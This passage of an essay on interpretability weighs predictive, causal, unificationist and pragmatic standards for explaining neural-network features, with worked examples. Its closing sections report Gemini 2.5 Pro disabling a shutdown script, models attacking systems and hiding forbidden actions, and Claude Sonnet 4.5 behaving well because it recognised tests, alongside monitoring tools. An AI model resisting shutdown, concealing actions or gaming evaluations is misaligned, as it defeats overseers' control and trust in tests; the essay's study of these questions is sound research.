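The ablation score that Bills and colleagues defined would also reveal the idle feature. The score's denominator is the change in the output when researchers replace a unit's activation with its average. For the idle feature that change is zero, so the score is undefined. The useful information is in the denominator, which measures how much the feature matters regardless of how it is described.

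The usual terms for this difference are "encoded" and "used". Information is encoded if someone can read it off an activation, and used if the model's output depends on it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* credits the distinction to Antverg and Belinkov. It also matters for probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover some property of the text from a model's activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. They add that a sparse feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. Such idle features are plausible because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, including any parts that later layers don't use.

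Ablation can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose a later neuron computes $\min(1, A + B)$ from two features, both with an activation of 1. Ablating either $A$ or $B$ alone leaves the result at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. So when ablating a feature has no effect, the model may not use it, or another feature may make up for its absence. Only ablating features in combination can distinguish these cases.

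### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing a feature shows whether it matters but reveals little about what information it carries. An interchange intervention is more specific. Researchers run the model on one input, the source, and record the activation of interest. They then run the model on a second input, the base, and replace the corresponding activation with the recorded one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the result as the output the model would give for the base if the chosen variables had the values they take for the source.

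*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* turns this into a test of a description. Write $M(x)$ for the whole state of the model on input $x$, and $a_t$ for neuron $a$'s activation at step $t$. The source $s$ supplies a value $z = \mathrm{GetVals}(M(s), a_t)$, and $M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the state of the model on the base $b$ with that value in place. If the neuron carries the influence of the concept in its description, then for every base and source

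$$\tau\big(M_{a_t \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $\tau$ picks out the behaviour of interest. Suppose that the description is "years", the base is "The year after 2023 is" and the source is "The year after 1999 is". With the neuron's activation from the source in place, the model should answer 2000. If it still answers 2024, then the neuron may encode the year, but swapping it isn't enough to change the year that the model uses. The task has to be one that the model always gets right, since otherwise a wrong answer might only show that the model is bad at adding one.

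This is a severe test for a single neuron. If twenty neurons share the job of carrying the year, each will fail, although the model uses all of them. Researchers therefore also swap directions. The technical name is a distributed interchange intervention, in which, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, one applies an invertible function to the activations, makes the swap, and then applies the inverse. In the simplest case the function is a rotation that turns the chosen direction into an axis. For a direction $v$ of length 1, swapping it changes the base activation $h_b$ to

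$$h_b' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\, v ,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

Interchange interventions can also test a hypothesis about several steps at once. In the framework of *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers write the hypothesis as a small causal model and match its variables to parts of the network. A hypothesis about capitals might have two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. Researchers can make the same swap in the small model and in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. At 100%, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), though in practice researchers who study large models aim for an approximate one.

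Like a simulation score, this accuracy measures predictive success. A defender of the predictive view could therefore treat interventionism as an extension of that view, keeping prediction as the test but also requiring a description to predict the effects of interventions. Woodward could accept most of that. But simulatability would no longer be the criterion, because a description could predict every activation correctly and still fail the test.

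### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example of an explanation that passes such a test comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The output alone doesn't show whether the model did the same or had memorised the answer from similar sentences in training.

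To find out, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons. It works much like a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates what the neurons compute instead of only reconstructing an activation. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features influenced which others and draw the result as an attribution graph. They named the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped similar features. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin".

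The graph was still only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with California as the intermediate step. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

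This last experiment is close to an interchange intervention, although the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying their exact values. If the model had encoded Texas only in features that didn't affect the answer, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference. The researchers named and grouped the features before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results.

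The Dallas example meets the interventionist's standard and goes a good way towards the mechanist's, since the graph shows a route as well as an effect. The route is incomplete because the method copies the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and treats them as fixed. It can trace information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but it can't explain why the model attended to that token. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to reason in two steps, through Texas, and use a shortcut at the same time.

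Input-side descriptions are a poor guide to what two of the features do on this prompt. One of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in Texas. That description is accurate, but the feature matters here because of its connection to Texas, not to law. Another feature is active where "Austin" is the likely next word, but it makes the model less likely to say "Austin". Someone who knew only when it was active would probably guess the opposite effect. Lindsey and colleagues often find such features in late layers, and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

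### States the model never reaches

A long-standing philosophical objection to interventionism is that nobody can manipulate some causes, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Neural networks have the opposite problem, because researchers can set any number in them to any value, including values and combinations that no real text would produce. A model's behavior in such a state may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Makelov and colleagues, among others, for the finding that plausible explanations of a network can be misleading.

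A small invented example shows how an interchange intervention could mislead. A layer contains two neurons. The first is $1$ when the prompt is about Texas and $-1$ when it is about California, but nothing reads it. The second is $0$ on all real text, though if it ever became negative it would push the model strongly towards "Sacramento". The model actually keeps track of the state somewhere else. Now consider the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Its activation is $1/\sqrt{2}$ on Texas prompts and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ on California prompts, so the description "Texas, as opposed to California" fits it perfectly. To swap it, take a Texas prompt as the base and a California prompt as the source:

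$$h_b' = (1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The second neuron is now at $-1$ and the model outputs "Sacramento". The direction has passed both the simulation test and the interchange test, but it has no effect in ordinary use. The swap changed the output by activating a connection that is normally dormant.

An interventionist can diagnose this within the theory. The first neuron holds the information, so it can be treated as the variable under test. The swap then violates Woodward's second condition, because it affects the output by a route that bypasses that neuron, just as a placebo works without the drug. More interventions would reveal the problem, since swapping the first neuron alone doesn't change the output, and swapping the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Researchers can also check whether the values they created ever occur on real text.

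Woodward's account also allows causal claims that hold only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks, but the proportional law is still a good explanation within its range. Likewise, a claim about a feature should come with the range of activations over which it holds, and a claim that holds only outside the model's normal range doesn't explain the model's normal behaviour.

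The objection partly applies to the Dallas case. The researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activations, which goes further than turning them off. They also sometimes needed a larger push to activate features for places that weren't US states. But a model in a meaningless state should usually give a meaningless answer, and three different interventions each changed the output as expected from the graph. A dormant connection could have produced one of these results, but it would be quite a coincidence if such connections had produced all three.

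Some researchers try to avoid the problem by building models differently. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a language model called Steerling-8B that learns by filling in hidden words, so hiding part of its input gives it the kind of input it saw throughout training. Just before the output, a special module adds up the contributions of concepts that people can understand, so each concept's effect at that stage can be calculated directly. On average benchmark performance, the model comes within about 10% of open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. This approach addresses the problem for models built this way, but it doesn't help explain the models most people use.

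### Explaining a substitute

Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, which could produce the same outputs as the original model through a different mechanism. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, a convenient substitute from which researchers draw conclusions about something else. They point out that researchers judge the substitute by whether its outputs match the original's, a test that two different mechanisms can pass equally well. Attribution graphs, the best-known success of the causal approach, therefore depend at one stage on the kind of predictive matching that the approach's supporters think is insufficient.

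Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in Claude, and that some of their checks on internal features are trivial. Their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer will agree with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. Šekrst and Geld accept that this helps a good deal. Claude itself answered "Sacramento", and a substitute that badly misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. But the features that the researchers manipulated still belonged to the substitute, so Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without eliminating it.

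Causal methods also don't always lead to a single answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two groups of researchers who studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. A mechanist can rightly reply that contradictory mechanisms should predict different results for some intervention, which researchers should then test. But finding that intervention may take a long time, and until then the two groups need some other reason to prefer one explanation.

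### The cost of each explanation

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though checking it with interventions can take longer. Each result covers one prompt and captures only a small part of what the model did with it. By comparison, EleutherAI estimated that its automated pipeline would cost $1,300 for 1.5 million features.

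Much of this work comes from the mechanist's requirement that an explanation trace how a feature affects the output, which takes a trained person an hour or more. Finding out whether a known feature affects the output on a given text takes only one more run of the model. This requires little compute for a few features, though it adds up over millions of features and many texts. An auditor who only needs to know whether a feature matters can therefore run the interventionist's test and skip the tracing.

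Mechanists can also reply that the effort needed to find an explanation has no bearing on what counts as one. If simulation takes less effort than intervention, it makes sense to use simulation to decide where to intervene. The Dallas study divided the work in a similar way. The researchers used texts that activated the features to identify the ones related to Texas, and used interventions to show that the model's answer depended on them.

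## The unificationist case

A simulation score measures the quality of one description, and an intervention usually tests one feature or a small group of them. Unificationists object to judging explanations one at a time. They think we understand something better when we see that it follows from the same few principles as many other things, so the worth of an explanation depends on what else it connects.

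### Fewer brute facts

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what we gain by explaining the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. From the laws of mechanics we can deduce that a gas will approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates its pressure, volume and temperature. If we could deduce nothing else from them, Friedman argued, we would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But from the same laws we can also deduce how fast gases diffuse, how much heat they absorb, how planets move and how bodies fall. Several facts that we had to accept separately now follow from one, and Friedman took explanation to be this reduction.

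The difficulty is how to count facts, since anyone can turn four laws into one by joining them with "and". Friedman counted a law as one only if it doesn't divide into parts that we could have separate grounds for accepting. Someone could have good evidence for the gas law and none about planets, so the joined law still counts as at least four. Critics have challenged this definition ever since. In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober show how to revise Friedman's theory to answer an objection from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, and then raise a new objection.

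In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) defended a different version of the idea and later developed it at length. Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them, such as "organisms with two copies of A develop P", where A must be a gene variant and P a trait. The best system of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning hard to fit, since a pattern that fits any argument unifies nothing. A derivation explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the best system, so we can't tell from the derivation alone whether it explains anything.

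Kitcher uses one of his examples to argue against the causal view. Over a century, a city's hospitals record 1.04 boys born for every girl. A complete causal history would cover every conception and pregnancy, and we would learn little from it. The better explanation is that evolution favours equal numbers at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before then. This explanation applies to any large human population.

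A single description can unify a feature's activity on thousands of tokens, but a million descriptions of a million features are still a million separate facts, even in one catalogue. Every description could have a simulation score of 0.97, and we would still not know why the model has these features or how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to naming all the beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. The superposition hypothesis is closer to what a unificationist wants, because it would use one geometrical principle to explain why a great many neurons each have several unrelated meanings.

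Unificationists can also say why a complete list of a network's multiplications is a poor explanation. The list, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", treats each input separately and is no simpler than the network.

### One bit of co-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these ideas into formulas, as part of a framework of "explanatory virtues", the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the observations and $P(x \mid E)$ the probability that explanation $E$ gives them. Then

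$$\mathrm{Desc}(E) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E), \qquad \mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

Descriptiveness is the sum of the log-probabilities that an explanation $E$ assigns to each observation by itself. Co-explanation is what $E$ gains by predicting the observations jointly, and the two add up to the log-probability of all the data under $E$. Unification is the co-explanation we should expect if $E$ is true, so it measures how strongly $E$ implies the observations are connected, before we see the data.

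Suppose that two features are each active on half of all tokens. One account treats them as independent, and the other says that they are always active together. Both give either feature a probability of 0.5 of being active. On a token where both are active, each account therefore has a descriptiveness of $2\log_2 0.5$, or −2 bits. But the first account gives the pair a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.5, so the second gains

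$$\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

of co-explanation, and the first gains nothing. The same holds on tokens where neither feature is active. If the features really do go together, the second account is 1,000 bits ahead after 1,000 tokens. Scoring feature by feature can't detect any of this, because the accounts make identical predictions about each feature alone. The second account also takes a bigger risk, since a single token with only one of the features active would refute it.

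A simulation score is closest to descriptiveness. Both measure how well a description fits one feature considered alone, though the simulation score is a correlation rather than a log-probability. Because the test texts are new, the score also captures some of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, which is an explanation's success on data that weren't available when someone proposed it. The score doesn't measure co-explanation or unification between features, and it doesn't penalize a rambling description if the simulator can use it.

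Someone who favours prediction can reasonably reply that the extra bit exists only because neither account looks at the text. A simulator does look at the text. If two descriptions let it predict both features with certainty, the joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities are both 1, so co-explanation is zero, however closely the features are connected. Co-explanation can be positive only when separate predictions leave some uncertainty. Typical simulation scores leave a great deal, but in the ideal case the benefit of unification has to be a saving in length.

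The framework measures that saving through a property called hard-to-varyness, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to all the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If we measure complexity as description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, then maximising this quantity means finding the shortest message that states both the explanation and the data. Suppose that it takes 20 bits to add "these two features are always active together". The addition saves one bit per token, so it pays for itself after 20 tokens. A rider such as "except in texts about beekeeping" also costs bits, and never earns them back unless the data bear it out.

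Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that explanations from sparse autoencoders do well on this test. Some features hardly affect what the model does next, so an explanation can include or change them almost freely. They also warn against pursuing unification alone, because conspiracy theories unify extremely well. These theories connect facts that nobody else thought were related, but they are enormously complex.

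### Two accounts of the same networks

The two groups of researchers who proposed contradictory mechanisms for one task were studying small networks that combine permutations, which here are rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two of the 120 possible permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer $c$ by $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, which is greatest when $c = ab$. In the main network they studied, the scores predicted from two representations accounted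 for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Keeping only that part of the outputs cut the network's loss by 70%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial one-dimensional case. It proposed that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a certain set of permutations, called a coset, such as all the permutations that put object 5 in first place. The neuron adds a learned number for the first input to one for the second, and the two cancel exactly when the answer is in the set. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

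Stander and colleagues then intervened on the network, as a mechanist would recommend. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers should stop them cancelling the other's, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value should make the coset test cleaner, and it lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

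These intervention results are only weak evidence for the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. The most important representation has five of these vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and a permutation shuffles them just as it shuffles the five objects. Each neuron projects one of these vectors onto a fixed direction. Its input weights are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because all permutations that send the vector to the same place give the same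 value. Wu and colleagues prove that input weights with both properties must have the new structure. Both teams were right about individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

The new account also explains why the networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which the earlier work left unexplained. A circuit uses one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first representation, which needs a set of only 5 vectors, takes 25 neurons, while the second, which needs 10, takes 100. This explanation resembles Kitcher's explanation of the birth ratio because it covers many training runs without tracing the history of any of them.

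Counting patterns would hardly have settled the original dispute, since each side offered a single pattern for the same task. Unification is more helpful in showing why the third account is better than either, because that account implies what was right in both and explains something neither did. But the third account's scope is limited, since Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined, even though all of them had both of the properties reported earlier.

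### Short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed grading an explanation of a network by how short it can make a proof that the network performs well. Because this test is stricter than prediction or intervention, they could measure how much they didn't understand. The crudest proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. It requires no understanding, but it is very long. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to cover many inputs with one argument.

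Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with nearly 17 million possible inputs. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Checking every input took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gave the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that treated the paths through the network separately took $2^{25}$, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. A proof that also used how attention grows with the number's size took $2^{21}$ and guaranteed at least 70.2%. The shorter proofs needed more understanding of the networks, and they guaranteed less because that understanding was imperfect.

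Wu and colleagues applied the method to the permutation networks. Their program takes a network's weights and an interpretation of each neuron, and builds an idealised network that fits the interpretation exactly. Because the new structure is symmetric, the program can check the idealised network with a single run. It then calculates the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised network's. For 45 of 100 networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The best proof they could build from the coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network.

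Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are the most promising of the four methods they review, because the proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together and generally require a causal account of the network. (Jaburi also co-wrote the permutation study.) A false explanation also can't earn a good grade, because the program must give a valid guarantee whatever interpretation it receives, so a wrong one only weakens the guarantee. When the proofs failed for about half the networks, Wu and colleagues examined those networks and found that many departed from the proposed structure.

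A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset account contains real discoveries but still scored zero, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when translating it into a proof. Interventions have the opposite bias, so it makes sense to use them alongside proofs. In this case, failing an intervention would have counted heavily against an account, while passing one counted for little.

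Neither method is much help with a catalogue of input-side descriptions, which leave out a feature's effects on the output. No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees for large language models, either.

### Compression and its limits

The flagpole problem also arises for any theory based on compression. Co-explanation is symmetrical, so the extra bit in the example is the same whether the first feature drives the second, the second drives the first, or the text drives both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kitcher replies to the original problem that we already have a pattern that derives the sizes of things from their origin and later changes. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give no new conclusions, and replacing the existing pattern with it would lose many, since plenty of objects cast no shadow.

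Barnes argued in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) that no such reply can work in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the point with the solar system. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' later positions from their earlier ones, and the earlier from the later. Both directions use the same laws and yield as many conclusions, but we ordinarily think that only the forward derivations explain. A unificationist could accept that both directions explain, although Kitcher didn't.

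For neural networks, the unificationist can take the direction of explanation from the order of the layers. That is sensible, but the order of the layers is part of the network's causal structure, so the direction doesn't come from unification. Kitcher held that our causal judgements derive from our efforts to unify. This is hard to believe about a system in which a researcher can overwrite an activation and watch the output change before having any theory of how the system works. Barnes's objection therefore seems decisive against unification as a complete account of explanation. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that, of two accounts that get the causes right, we should prefer the one that unifies more.

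Another worry is that networks may not be simple inside. When Gross and colleagues replaced parts of a network with simpler approximations, the actual errors were small. But they had no short argument for why the errors stayed small when combined, so their proof had to allow for the worst case, which made its guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short reason exists, and propose settling for guarantees about typical errors instead. Unificationists can answer that their theory doesn't claim that networks are simple. If some of a network's behavior has no shorter description, those facts are brute, and recognizing this is better than inventing a pattern.

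Researchers who favor simplicity might still choose a simple but false explanation over a complicated but true one. The formula for hard-to-varyness partly reduces this risk, because the penalty for length is fixed while the penalty for wrong predictions grows with the data. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things and the test texts include both, the longer description that covers both will score better once there is enough data.

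An explanation's simplicity also depends on the language we write it in. If English had a single word for "full stops in prose and semicolons in computer code", a description that now looks like a patched-up list would be as short as "full stops". This dependence has a limit in the mathematical theory of complexity, where switching from one programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily exceed the length of a one-sentence description.

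Researchers can fix the language before comparing accounts, and some choices are easier to defend than others. Work on sparse autoencoders usually measures simplicity by the number of active features, which favors huge dictionaries of very narrow features. Description length also includes the bits needed to identify each active feature. Identifying one takes 12 bits with 4,096 features and about 20 with a million, so splitting a feature into narrower ones adds bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length avoided unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They still regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

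Even with a good measure, the shortest description may be useless to a reader. A file-compression program can shrink a network's weights, but reading the compressed file wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. To address this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a further virtue, local decodability, which means that a reader can look up one part of an explanation without unpacking the whole. How much this helps depends on the reader and what they need to find.

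## The pragmatic case

Predictivists, mechanists and unificationists each want one standard for every explanation, though they disagree about what it is. Pragmatists doubt that there is one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His argument starts from the fact that the words of a why-question rarely settle what someone is asking. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate an apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of giving it back, and "He was hungry" answers only the last question.

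### Questions with a contrast

Van Fraassen represents a why-question by three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle .$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to be explained. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and its alternatives, such as "Adam ate the apple" and "Adam gave the apple back". The relevance relation $R$ determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may be told that the heart pumps it, if they want a cause, or that the tissues need oxygen, if they want a function. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". A good answer cites a true $A$ that favours the topic over the alternatives.

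A why-question also assumes that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neuron is active on both Korean text and academic citations, so nobody can explain why it is active on one rather than the other.

Van Fraassen used this account to answer the flagpole problem, with a story about a man who builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. He argued that in this story the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Most mechanists would reply that the builder's intention explains the height, and that intentions are causes like any others. That reply seems right to me about the tower, but it doesn't refute the account of contrasts.

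The full-stop neuron shows why the contrast matters. Suppose someone asks why the neuron is active at the twelfth token and not at the eleventh. "The twelfth token is a full stop" is a complete answer, because the eleventh token isn't one. Now suppose that ablating the neuron makes a capitalised next word less likely, and someone asks why the output changed. This question compares two runs of the model on the same text, one with the neuron's activation and one without. The twelfth token is a full stop in both runs, so "active on full stops" can't explain the difference. An answer has to describe what the activation does to the output, such as raising the probability of a capitalised word.

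Real features raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both look like features for "green". Only one affects the model's answer when it is asked the colour of grass. The other affects the answer when the question is about green's hex code, the number that represents the colour in web pages.

Simulation tests have contrast classes too, since the researchers choose the texts on which a feature is inactive. For example, EleutherAI's feature for "stop" is active when the word follows "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" explains why the feature is active there and not on "table" or "river", but it can't explain why the feature is inactive on "bus stop". The description therefore scores high against random text and low against other uses of "stop". On van Fraassen's account, neither score is more correct than the other, because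 the description is being judged as an answer to a different question in each test.

The standard objection to this account, which Kitcher and Salmon made in 1987, is that it puts no limits on the relevance relation. If an astrologer asks why a president died on a certain date and counts only the positions of the planets as relevant, the planets explain the death on this account. Van Fraassen can say that scientists would reject the astrologer's question, but then the science of the day rules out bad explanations, and the theory of questions adds little. The problem is milder for neural networks, because researchers largely agree on which relations are worth asking about and experiments can show whether each one holds.

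### Answering a question and passing a test

People who call themselves pragmatists about interpretability may mean either of two things. One is van Fraassen's claim that what counts as an explanation depends on the question being asked. The other is that we should judge an explanation by whether it helps someone succeed at a practical task.

The philosopher Andrés Páez is closer to the first. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Páez argued that an explanation is meant to make a model understandable to particular people, so researchers need an account of understanding before they can say which explanations are good. Páez would relax the demand that explanations be strictly true, because a simplified approximation may be the only way to understand a very large model. But Páez criticised purely functional approaches, which look only at what an explanation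 does for its users.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, defended the second claim in a series of 2023 essays that took an engineer's view. He imagines someone who hypothesizes that a neuron in an image model detects dogs. In Casper's view, running some pictures through the model and seeing the neuron respond to dogs is too weak a test. For him, the hypothesis starts to mean something when the person can do something useful with it. The uses he accepts are predicting how the model will handle new inputs, guiding edits to the model, and replacing the model with something simpler, but not predicting a feature's activations.

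Casper complained that researchers seldom held their tools to this standard. Four of the papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had "interpretability" in the title, and Casper thought none of them tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. Casper and colleagues then built their own test. They hid 12 triggers in image models and checked whether nine existing tools helped people identify the triggers from a list of options. On average, even the better tools failed more than half the time.

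The two claims are independent. Van Fraassen requires the $A$ in "because $A$" to be true, so a false description is never a correct answer, however much it helps. An engineer could grade every description on a single benchmark without considering what question anyone was asking. The first claim is also much less controversial. Woodward's what-if questions already contain a contrast, and an interventionist can agree that different questions about a neuron need different answers.

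### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Two of the signatories, Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, had earlier done this kind of reverse-engineering when they co-wrote the matrix account of the permutation networks.

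Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons. More capable models had made new questions open to experiment. Ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, in which large models work through long chains of reasoning in complicated environments. The team also suspected that networks combine some understandable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They were content to work with the understandable part and leave the rest unexplained.

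For much of 2024, the team measured progress on sparse autoencoders by how accurately an autoencoder with a given sparsity could reconstruct activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. Simulation scores have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B learned to write descriptions of its own features that scored slightly higher than the existing ones, but it is hard to say what an auditor could do with the new descriptions that wasn't possible before.

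Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task that they can test on today's models and whose success would convince them they were getting closer to the goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including just reading what the model writes. The team followed this advice when it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through a list of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

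This investigation answered a why-question without using any features. It compared two prompts, so a difference between them was the right kind of answer. It did not identify which parts of Gemini weighed one instruction against the other.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's output may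 reveal less than it used to.

That makes tools that turn activations into text attractive. One of them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but they are useful as a second check because they can catch problems that don't show up in what the model writes. NLAs call for particular caution because their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* acknowledges (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026).

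The two teams use tasks somewhat differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds tasks valuable for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and worries about focusing on them too much. In its statement, the DeepMind team recommends tasks because researchers fool themselves easily. That is a reason to treat success on a task as evidence that an explanation is correct, but the team doesn't claim that usefulness makes it correct.

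### Useful for the wrong reason

A false description can be useful. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. If success on the task were all that mattered, the turning sphere would be a good explanation of the night sky.

DeepMind's own leading example shows how this could happen in a safety test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. The natural explanation is that the model now treated the situations as real and behaved as it otherwise would. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might also carry concepts related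 to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour. They don't believe this happened, but they think researchers should check for it.

Both explanations predict the same 8%, so raising the rate can't show which is true. The difference matters when deciding whether to release the model, because if the second explanation is true, the model might never misbehave outside the test. To find out which is true, researchers would have to learn what else the direction does, perhaps by subtracting it in situations unrelated to tests, or by making the tests more realistic and leaving the activations unchanged.

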